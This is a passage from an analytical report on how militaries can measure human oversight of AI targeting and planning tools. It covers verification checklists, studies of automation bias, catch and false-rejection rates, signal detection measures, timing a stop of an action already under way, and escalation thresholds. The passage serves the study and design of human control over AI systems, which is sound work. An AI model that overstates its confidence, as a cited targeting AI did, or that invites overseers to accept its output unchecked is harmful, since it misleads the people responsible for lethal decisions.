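Only the first question is directly about verification, but a commander can answer it with a bare "yes", so an evaluator should give a GO only if the answer names the evidence. The second involves a real check if someone made the damage estimate separately, but not if the same software produced both the target and the estimate. An officer can answer the third from the screen. For the fourth, the lawyer can check the commander's authority against the written rules, but that does not test any fact about the target.

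The fifth question is the hardest to answer by rote because it can't be answered with "yes". The question doesn't verify anything by itself, but a commander who replies "I'd ask how old the radar data are" has identified a gap. The evaluator can compare the reply with the gaps that the exercise control team built into the scenario. Officers will learn stock replies if the scenarios don't vary.

Thirty seconds of legal advice leaves only six seconds for each question in the script and its answer. A unit could settle the rules of engagement and the data's usual origin before the shift begins, and keep the thirty seconds for the first and last questions.

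### Whether people check

Telling people to check is not enough if they don't reliably do it when it matters. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. There was no measurable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers. People who trusted chatbots less checked more.

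Opening more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy either. One likely reason is that the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results, so a web search could turn up the same mistakes. Consulting another AI was associated with better answers overall, but the association was not significant when the chatbot was wrong. An evaluator who counts the sources an officer opened would therefore learn little about how well she checked.

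The closest military evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They answered, usually saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, where a guide let them confirm the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials. A comparison group of 702 young people who had attended university did so in 9.0%.

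Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). This supports telling a staff how well its tool performed in tests. However, the cadets were volunteers, the comparison group answered three years earlier, and the researchers recorded answers but not whether anyone consulted the guide. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but they did not test this.

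*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which trained physicians scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of the AI suggestions available to them were wrong. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, since every participant took it, but it does show that completing such a course is poor evidence that someone will catch a wrong recommendation.

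Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists made errors from automation bias in about 7% of cases, and that time pressure made the errors more severe but no more frequent. There may have been too few errors to detect a change in frequency. Shaw and Nave gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Of those who consulted it and got a wrong answer, 72.3% followed it with a thirty-second limit and 74.6% with no limit, although the limit did reduce accuracy overall. A staff with plenty of time may still not check, so an evaluator should not assume that a slow decision was made carefully.

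Rewards and feedback made a bigger difference. In another experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the rest. The experiment combined the two changes, so either could be responsible. Even with both, people followed most of the wrong answers. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so the result is a better guide to individual drills than to staff exercises. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) also recommends software prompts that make users pause and verify, but the experiments did not test them.

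### Weak and improved measures

If habits vary this much, a performance measure has to be worded so that evaluators can see the checking and give little credit for a perfunctory check.

| Weak measure | Why it fails | Improved measure |
|---|---|---|
| The staff reviewed the AI recommendation | A glance at the screen is enough | Before the decision, the staff compared each critical claim with a current source that the tool did not use, and recorded a detail found only in that source |
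| The operator stated the confidence score and model version | The operator can read both aloud from the screen | The operator stated the tool's tested error rate for this type of target, and named the independent source checked or reported that there was none |
| The staff verified all AI outputs | Nobody has time, so the staff will sign for checks it did not make | The staff listed the claims that would change the decision if false, checked them in order of consequence, and told the commander which ones remained unchecked |

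To score the last of these, the control team should prepare its own list of critical claims before the exercise. The evaluator marks NO GO if the staff's list omits any of them. Without this comparison, a staff could pass by listing only the claims that are easy to check.

When there is time, the evaluator can also use a method from the experiments with cadets and physicians, who answered once before they saw the AI's advice and again afterwards. The officer writes down what she sees in the drone feed before she opens the recommendation. The evaluator can then see whether she changed her view and, if so, ask what evidence persuaded her. This is rarely possible when she has ninety seconds and an alert is already on the screen.

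### How much to check

A rule to verify everything would cancel the time the tool saves. In *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), four Brazilian Air Force analysts took an average of 26.5 minutes over a ten-question doctrine test, and three of them got every answer right. The AI finished in 7.1 minutes and got eight right. Its two mistakes are a reason to check its answers, but if an analyst reworked all ten questions, the total would be 33.6 minutes, longer than doing the test without the AI. The AI was also running in a fast mode, and the researchers consider the standard mode essential for auditability and verification.

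Long products make this worse. Yazan and colleagues cite research finding that almost 90% of statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking. If a draft plan contains 40 such claims, and each takes 45.8 seconds to trace, as it did for people who had the full article in front of them, tracing them all takes about half an hour. Finding independent evidence for each would take much longer. The officer might also spend her time confirming road names before she checks the enemy's strength.

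A standard can instead set the depth of checking by what would happen if the claim were wrong, and state what the staff must do when time runs out. A proponent could start from something like this:

| If the claim is wrong | Minimum check | If there is no time |
|---|---|---|
| The staff loses some effort and can easily correct it | Trace a random sample to the original documents | Mark the product as unchecked |
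| The commander would choose a different plan, or friendly troops would be at risk | Trace the claim and compare it with one independent source | Tell the commander that the claim is unconfirmed |
| A strike could kill civilians or hit friendly troops | Compare the claim with two independent sources, or with the only one available if the target is about to move | Refer the decision or do not strike, unless the commander has authorized such strikes in advance |

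Ranking claims also takes time, so a unit should do some of it beforehand. For strikes, the critical claims nearly always concern the target's identity and location, the age of the evidence and the presence of civilians. The officer with ninety seconds should already know that list and go straight to the drone feed.

The ranking can be wrong, since a claim that looks minor may matter. Checking a random sample of the minor claims gives some protection. If a plan contains 50 minor claims and five are false, an officer who checks ten at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one false claim. That chance is far too low for a claim on which lives depend, but the sample helps her judge the quality of the rest of the document. If she finds an error, she should check other claims from the same source, because the tool may have misread the whole source.

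## Measuring acceptance and override

A check is useful only if it affects what the officer does with the recommendation. Software logs make it easy to count how often a staff overrides its tool, but the count alone doesn't show whether the staff rejected the wrong recommendations or the right ones. A commander therefore can't conclude from a low count that the staff approves recommendations without checking them. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the log shows that the staff rejected 12. If the staff rejected all 10 wrong ones and 2 right ones, it handled 98 correctly. If it rejected 12 right ones and accepted all 10 wrong ones, it handled only 78 correctly.

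### The four cases

To interpret an override, an evaluator has to know whether the recommendation was right.

| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **AI is wrong** | Miss | Catch |

Two rates summarize the table:

- Catch rate = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations
- False rejection rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

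An assessment needs both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, because a staff can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything and avoid false rejections by accepting everything.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, produces misses, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject that output without good reason, produces false rejections. But a single miss doesn't prove automation bias, because the officer may have checked carefully and been unlucky, or reached the same wrong conclusion before she saw the recommendation.

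### Why overall accuracy cannot be the standard

Suppose 90 of the 100 recommendations are right and 10 are wrong, and the staff rejects 6 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones. Its catch rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its false rejection rate is 6 out of 90, or about 6.7%. It handles 90 recommendations correctly, accepting 84 right ones and rejecting 6 wrong ones. A staff that accepted all 100 without looking would also handle 90 correctly.

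The tie follows from how rare the errors are. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then:

Share handled correctly = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false rejection rate)

With *p* at 10%, the false rejection rate counts nine times as much as the catch rate, so the staff beats blind acceptance only if its catch rate is more than nine times its false rejection rate. Here it is exactly nine times. For a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, the catch rate would have to be more than 49 times the false rejection rate. A staff that caught 98% of that tool's errors and rejected only 2% of its correct recommendations would score no better than one that accepted every recommendation without checking.

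An accuracy standard would therefore reward a staff for trusting a good tool blindly. It can also favor a procedure that catches fewer of the AI's errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI on ten existing datasets, including medical diagnoses, deepfake videos and news headlines. In one, a person saw the AI's advice and made the decision. In the other, a person and the AI judged the case separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The tiebreaker method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the advice directly rejected it 80% of the time. The tiebreaker method was still more accurate because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Higher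 overall accuracy may justify missing more of the AI's errors when sorting book reviews, but not when choosing targets.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people changed their answers after seeing its advice. They argue that none of these figures shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

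### Sensitivity and bias

A staff can improve its catch rate by getting better at recognizing errors or by rejecting more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

The method has two measures. Sensitivity, written *d'* and pronounced "d-prime", is how well someone tells wrong recommendations from right ones. Bias, written *c*, is how much evidence the person wants before rejecting one. It is a threshold, and is not the same thing as automation bias. The formulas are:

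- *d'* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the staff in the example, *z*(60%) is 0.25 and *z*(6.7%) is −1.50, which gives a *d'* of 1.75 and a *c* of 0.62. A *d'* of zero would mean the staff rejected right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. A positive *c* means the staff is reluctant to reject recommendations.

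Suppose another staff rejects 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 17 of the 90 right ones. Its *d'* is 1.72, almost the same as the first staff's, but its *c* is close to zero. It recognizes errors about as well as the first staff but needs less evidence to reject a recommendation. It handles only 81 of the 100 recommendations correctly, but it accepts half as many wrong ones.

The difference matters to a trainer because a staff with a low *d'* needs better sources or more practice in checking, while a staff with a good *d'* and the wrong *c* can already spot errors and needs guidance from its commander about how cautious to be. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that two software interfaces can produce equal accuracy while leading their users to demand different amounts of evidence.

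Some researchers, including Berger and colleagues, treat accepting right advice as the signal, whereas the formulas above use rejecting wrong advice. This leaves *d'* unchanged but reverses the sign of *c*. The formulas also fail when either rate is 0% or 100%, which is common in a short exercise. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. With 10 wrong and 90 right recommendations, this would give a staff that accepted everything a *d'* of about 0.85, even though it never told wrong advice from right. The evaluator should therefore always report the raw counts as well.

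### What the errors cost

Accuracy and *d'* both weight every mistake equally when used to compare the two staffs. In targeting, a miss could lead to a strike on a clinic, while a false rejection could let a rocket launcher escape and fire on friendly troops. The table adds up the harm from each staff's mistakes under different assumptions, counting the less harmful kind of mistake as one unit.

| Staff | Misses | False rejections | Both cost the same | A miss costs 10 times as much | A false rejection costs 3 times as much |
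|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Rejects 6 wrong, 6 right | 4 | 6 | 10 | 46 | 22 |
| Rejects 8 wrong, 17 right | 2 | 17 | 19 | 37 | 53 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 270 |

When a miss does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the most suspicious staff that still uses the tool does best, and the example staff no longer ties with blind acceptance. When a false rejection does three times as much harm as a miss, blind acceptance does best. This could apply to a crew defending a ship against missiles, as long as the system's errors waste interceptors and don't kill anyone.

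Rejecting a machine's output is not always the safe choice. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgment.

The commander should decide before the exercise how heavily to weigh false acceptances against false rejections, because afterwards it would be easy to choose a ratio that makes the staff look good. One ratio will rarely suit a whole exercise. A false rejection wastes a few hours of work if the target is a bridge that will still be there tomorrow, but it may lead to deaths if the target is a launcher about to fire. The evaluator can group recommendations by how serious an error would be and report the two rates for each group.

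### The West Point experiment

The closest military evidence on both kinds of error is an aircraft identification experiment in which Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public. They emailed cadets in a mandatory international relations course, and the 44.6% who took part received a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group came from an identical survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and included only people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

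Participants first practiced on five aircraft, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten timed rounds that followed, the researchers varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. These combinations, plus a condition with no advice, made nine conditions.

In the five harder rounds, the researchers completely hid one of the three features that identified an aircraft, so participants could not confirm the answer for themselves. They excluded these rounds when they measured automation bias and algorithm aversion. They counted a trial as automation bias if the participant switched to the AI's wrong answer, and as algorithm aversion if the participant did not follow its correct answer.

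| Measure | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias, as a share of those trials | 3.9% (20 trials) | 9.0% (143 trials) |
| Automation bias when the AI was wrong, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of those trials | 44.4% (229 trials) | 45.1% (718 trials) |

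The difference between cadets and the public was statistically significant for automation bias but not for algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less aversion, but the results did not support this. They concluded that people in both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice.

The second conclusion is doubtful because the aversion figures are probably much too high. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have had correct advice. The 229 cases of aversion would be 89% of those. Cadets who identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count seems to include cases where cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*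 (2025) warns that when a person's first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The published figures therefore do not provide a false rejection rate for cadets.

The automation bias result is more reliable, but its cause is unclear. The comparison group scored 52% in practice on a task with two possible answers, barely better than chance, and people who can't do a task have less reason to defend their answers. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1% of the time) as after advice from an AI (6.5%). The experiment may mostly have measured a general willingness to take advice, whether from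 people or machines.

Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets' training only tentatively, and say that the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of their paper. Every cadet had attended West Point, so there was no untrained group of cadets for comparison. The cadets also knew more about AI than the comparison group, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of that group. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with noncommissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. They add that standing procedures could cause harm even if no individual is biased, for example by requiring staffs to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

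The experiment covered only mistakes that people make by following bad advice. It did not test whether they would act when the system failed to alert them. A targeting staff faces that problem when its tool leaves a hospital off the map. The staff then has no recommendation to accept or reject, so the error falls outside the four cases. The evaluator needs to count separately how many planted omissions the staff noticed.

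### Too much reliance or too little

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, and later studies found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

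Accurate tools can make this worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Pfaff reports a related argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because less reliable systems keep people alert.

Several recent studies have found the opposite problem. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed, people mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was right. When advice contradicted that answer, they rejected it 80% of the time if the advice was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. Those averages give a *d'* of only about 0.4.

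*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from AI. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from right advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. One strong team relied on AI too little, a weak team relied on it too much, and middling teams relied on it most appropriately. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. A staff with two AI tools could make the same mistake if it treats agreement from one of them as confirmation.

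*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing requests for court rulings against parties who had not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with an AI assistant followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the mistakes, and they gained more from right advice than they lost from wrong advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reported less encouraging results on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers helped them when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, and they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A military staff would most need human judgment on uncertain cases like these.

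The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the task, the people and how they receive the advice. A brigade cannot learn from these studies whether its own staff is too trusting or too suspicious. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The remedies are uncertain too. Asking people to think before they see the advice, or giving them a second opinion, tended to help. Showing them the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, so a confidence score on the screen may do little to improve a staff's decisions.

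Most of the studies in that review asked people for an answer before showing them the advice, which allows two further measures. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share in which the person kept the first answer. Both measures isolate the influence of the advice, while the catch rate also includes errors the officer would have made without it. When there is time to record a first answer, an evaluator can use these two measures to find out why a staff's catch rate is low. The catch rate should still be the main measure, because a wrong strike does the same damage whether the error began with the officer or the AI.

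### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures require someone to know whether the AI was right. The exercise control team knows this for a vehicle on a map, but a draft plan may have no single right answer.

The most reliable substitute is to seed an error in a part of the plan that has a right answer. For example, the plan could send a 70-ton tank over a bridge that can hold only 40 tons. The evaluator can then score whether the staff caught the error, without scoring debatable choices such as whether to attack from the north.

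Trainers can also score some decisions against the law. Drinkall measured how often his AI models chose civilian targets and, separately, how often they chose dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes. He did not try to compare the models with an objectively correct strategy. A trainer could do the same with people by counting how many of the civilian objects in an AI's draft target list remain when the staff sends the list to the commander. Dual-use targets are harder to score, since a power station may be lawful to attack in one situation and unlawful in another.

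For the rest, a panel of experienced officers can judge the recommendations. They should work separately before the exercise, with the same information as the staff and without knowing which options came from an AI. If at least four out of five agree that a recommendation is unacceptable, the evaluator can treat it as wrong. If they split, the evaluator should leave it out of both rates and score only how the staff reached its decision.

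When real errors are rare, a few mistakes by the panel can badly distort the catch rate. Suppose the panel correctly identifies all 10 wrong recommendations in the running example but also labels 5 of the 90 right ones as wrong. The evaluator then counts 15 errors. The staff rejected 6 of the real ones and, at its usual rate for right recommendations, would have rejected an average of about 0.3 of the other 5. Its measured catch rate falls from 60% to about 42%, although the staff did nothing differently. Errors planted by the control team do not carry this risk.

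Evaluators can score some qualities of a decision without an answer key. Pfaff describes eight criteria from Peters and colleagues: appropriateness, correctness, timeliness, completeness, relevance, the decision-maker's confidence, consistency between intended and actual outcomes, and contribution to mission success. During an exercise, an evaluator could judge whether a decision was timely, fitted the commander's intent and took account of the important facts. Scoring correctness would still require an answer key. Confidence is a poor guide because a staff can be sure of a bad plan.

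### Sound decisions that turn out badly

Suppose an officer checks the suspected launcher against the drone feed and accepts, but the target is an inflatable decoy. In the table of four cases, this is a miss. It should count against her if she could have detected the decoy, for example if she had time to use an available thermal camera that would have shown a cold engine. If nothing available to her could have exposed the decoy, the evaluator should leave the case out of her catch rate and record it as an error that the staff could not have detected.

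An officer can also reject a wrong recommendation for a bad reason. She might reject a strike on a clinic because she misread the grid reference and thought the target was out of range. Her rejection counts as a catch in the rate, but her recorded reason should earn a NO GO. If an exercise includes only ten wrong recommendations, one or two lucky catches would noticeably inflate the rate.

The evaluator should score the reasoning before learning what happened to the target, so that the outcome doesn't influence the score. In an exercise, the control team can easily withhold the result until the evaluator has filled in the form.

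### Partial edits

Staff officers often change a recommendation without rejecting it, particularly when the AI has drafted a document. An officer who rewrites a paragraph could be correcting an AI error, rejecting something that was right, or changing the wording to suit their taste. The evaluator should therefore break the draft into separate claims and choices, and score each one.

Suppose an AI drafts a plan with 20 elements, 2 of which contain seeded errors. The officer makes five edits. She corrects one of the errors and misses the other. She also changes four elements that were already right. Three of those changes are harmless rewording, but the fourth puts a fuel convoy on a closed road. Her catch rate is 50%. The finished plan has as many errors as the draft, two, even though the software would record five human edits as evidence of close supervision.

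The evaluator should count a change as a false rejection only if it replaces something right with something wrong or removes something the plan needs. Harmless rewording takes time but should not count. The evaluator should also distinguish between finding an error and fixing it. An officer who notices that a battery is out of range but replaces it with another that is also out of range has found the error but not fixed it.

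*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a similar approach to score how people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. It counted missed errors as over-reliance, and needless corrections or doubts about error-free work as under-reliance. It also compared prompts meant to make people think. Those prompted about the plan's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those asked "what if" questions missed the most. The effect was modest, but it suggests that a prompt's wording affects how many errors reviewers miss.

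*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the method on short financial briefs, each with either no mistake or one wrong figure, such as transposed digits or a number from an earlier period. The reviewer was an AI model. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed it, and the errors it missed were ones it had not looked up. People may well overlook a mistake in front of them, so an evaluator should record both whether the officer opened the source that exposed the error and whether she then changed the draft.

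### Stopping a system that is already acting

Unlike rejecting a recommendation, which prevents an action, stopping a system interrupts one already under way, so the evaluator needs to time it. In the ninety-second scenario, the tool sends a fire order as soon as the officer accepts. Suppose the rocket battery will launch 60 seconds after that order, and a bus pulls up beside the target before the launch.

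| Event | Seconds after the fire order |
|---|---|
| The bus appears on the drone feed | 15 |
| The officer says "bus" | 27 |
| She presses "stop" | 33 |
| The battery confirms that it has canceled the launch | 48 |
| Planned launch | 60 |

She took 12 seconds to notice the bus and another 6 to act on it. The network and the battery crew then took 15 seconds to stop the launch, with 12 seconds to spare. If they had needed 30 seconds, the rockets would have left before the battery could cancel, even though she had performed just as well. The evaluator should record her time and the system's time separately, so that officers aren't retrained for delays caused by a slow connection.

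The evaluator needs confirmation from the battery that it will not fire, because a light on the "stop" button does not show that the stop worked. The evaluator should also check that no duplicate order is waiting and that the tool has not sent the same target to another officer, who might accept it.

The share of trials in which the action stopped before the deadline is a better measure than the officer's average time to notice the danger, because the average leaves out trials in which she never noticed it. If she notices after 10 seconds in three trials and never notices in two, her average is still 10 seconds. The exercise should also include alarming but harmless events, such as a bus that passes well outside the danger area. Otherwise an officer could earn a perfect score by stopping every strike. Catch rate and false rejection rate apply to stops as well as to recommendations.

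The deadline depends on the system. Nobody can call back unguided rockets after launch, so the deadline is the launch. An autonomous weapon that attacks one target after another does more damage the longer it runs. If it engaged a new target every ten seconds, the 33 seconds between the first sign of trouble and the confirmed stop would allow three more attacks. For such a weapon, the evaluator should count the engagements after the first sign of trouble.

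Noticing the emergency is likely to be the weakest step. Zerilli and colleagues, as Pfaff summarizes them, warn that attention eventually fades when people do little except monitor a display. A test in the first five minutes of a shift would not detect this, so the control team should sometimes stage the emergency several hours in, after a long run of strikes in which nothing went wrong.

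## Measuring escalation, pausing and refusal

An officer who rejects a recommendation decides the matter herself. Sometimes she should instead refer the decision to the person it belongs to, or wait because another minute of drone footage would settle the question. An evaluator can hear her refer a decision more easily than he can see her check a source, but scoring the referral is harder because it can reflect good judgment or an attempt to avoid responsibility.

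### Five behaviors and their signs

| Behavior | What the evaluator should see | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | She tells the commander or legal adviser what needs deciding, what she knows and when the opportunity ends | Copying someone into a message |
| Second approval | Another officer records a decision, and the source he checked, before the strike | A second signature under the first officer's reason |
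| Pause | She names the missing fact, where it will come from and when she will decide | Saying "wait" with no end time |
| Fault report | She sends an example and the tool's version to someone who can warn other users, and that person acknowledges it | Rejecting one bad recommendation and moving on |
| Refusal | She tells whoever gave the order that she will not carry it out and why, and reports it | Letting the clock run out |

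A referral is useful only if the other person has time to answer. In the ninety-second case the legal adviser needs thirty seconds, so an officer who calls after seventy seconds will get the answer ten seconds too late. The evaluator should record whether the officer called and when.

A fault report can fail to reach anyone who could act on it, as happened with an analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site. According to The Decoder, which cites the LA Times, analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards without anyone updating the record, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. An evaluator who checked only whether the analyst reported the problem would give a GO. A control team can test the whole reporting route by making the same fault appear on a different officer's screen an hour later and checking whether the warning reached that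 officer first.

Refusing an order, unlike the ordinary override of a recommendation, means confronting a person. The Cove's article ends by reminding Australian officers, "You can say no." An exercise should require refusal only for plainly unlawful orders, such as one to strike a working hospital with no military use, and a lawyer should write the answer key. If an order is doubtful, the staff should first ask for clarification. The exercise should also include lawful orders that sound harsh, so that a staff can't score well by refusing anything unpleasant.

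### When referral is right

A simple rule is to refer a decision when the chance of error multiplied by the harm it would cause is greater than the harm caused by delay. If a wrong strike causes 100 units of harm and the delay from asking the commander causes 5, a soldier following this rule would refer the decision when the chance of error is above 5%.

- At an 8% chance of error, the expected cost of deciding alone is 8. That is more than 5, so the officer should refer.
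- At a 3% chance, the expected cost is 3, so she should decide.

The break-even point is the penalty for delay divided by the penalty for error, here 5%. If the launcher is about to fire and the penalty for delay is 10 instead, the break-even point rises to 10%, and she should decide even with an 8% chance of error. The commander should set these penalties before the exercise, as with those for misses and false rejections.

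The rule assumes that the person she asks will get the answer right. If the commander would correct only half of the errors referred to him, referring a case with an 8% chance of error prevents 4 units of harm but causes 5. She would do better to pause for the drone if it would expose more of the errors in the same time.

She also needs a believable figure for the chance of error, and the system's confidence score may not give her one. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting AI that in 2021 was about 25% accurate in real conditions, while its stated confidence was 90%. An officer who trusted that score would have put the chance of error at 10% when it was really about 75%. If a mistake meant a loss of 20 units and delay a loss of 5, she would have calculated an expected loss of 2 from deciding alone and done so because it was less than the loss from delay, although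 the true figure was 15. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are probably out of date.

For plans, there may be no such figure. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a puzzle. What the enemy commander intends is closer to a mystery, and an officer who gave an 8% chance of error for a judgment about it would be making the number up. For plans, a unit can use triggers that don't need a probability, such as "the plan depends on an assumption that nobody has confirmed".

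The rule also leaves out authority and law. An officer must refer a decision that her commander has not delegated to her, even when she is certain. If she believes a building is a clinic with only patients inside, striking it is unlawful, however much harm delay would cause. The evaluator should apply legal duties and limits of authority first, and use the rule only for the choices that remain.

### Thresholds that already send strikes upward

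Military staffs already use estimates of civilian harm to refer some strikes automatically for higher approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes up to five levels of analysis. At the first four, an analyst looks for civilian people or property inside a hazard area around the target. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level, which usually brings tighter restrictions on the weapon and how the crew delivers it. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties. If the estimate exceeds a cutoff in the rules of engagement, the target is "sensitive" and goes through a special approval process. With a cutoff of five, for example, that process starts at an estimate of six.

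A trigger like this suits a training standard because two evaluators would nearly always agree on whether a staff had followed it. But the cutoff is a policy choice that can change. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018. Before that, a strike above it could go to the head of the air operations center, the combatant commander, the defense secretary or the president.

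Who must approve a strike has changed just as much. CBS News describes a leaked study of American drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, when each strike needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president. In the air war against the Islamic State, strikes with a higher risk to civilians initially went to US Central Command for approval. From the fall of 2015, the Pentagon let the general running the war approve more of them himself because fleeting targets can escape while a commander waits for permission, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). In 2025, partly because of slow responses, the Trump administration loosened the rules further and let senior officers strike targets with an official terrorist designation without asking the White House, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration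 eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). Because a referral required one year may not be required in another, the conditions of the task have to state the current thresholds.

These triggers have a more serious weakness for AI. They measure the harm a strike would do around a target, assuming the staff has identified the target correctly. The Joint Chiefs' instruction says that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the analyst may count the nearby houses but not the children in the school. The no-strike list might not catch the error, because the instruction required commands to keep the list in the military's main intelligence database, where one outdated record could make both checks wrong. A staff therefore needs a second kind of trigger, based on doubt about what the target is.

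The Joint Chiefs also warned that the methodology should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". An officer who doubts the target's identity can pause without going against this warning, because she is questioning whether it is a legal military target. The instruction also does not change anyone's duties under the law of war, so a strike below the cutoff can still be unlawful.

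### The second approver and the bias flag

The Cove's article proposes two procedures that come closer to this second kind of trigger. Its "second pair of eyes" rule requires another authority to approve AI-recommended strikes that meet a set threshold. That threshold could be a category of collateral damage, a probability of civilian harm, or a partner nation's involvement in supplying the recommendation. The bias flag marks recommendations when the training data is suspect because its origin is unknown, a partner provided it, or someone recently updated the model.

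The article leaves the details to each unit. The right-hand column below shows how a brigade might fill them in, with invented entries.

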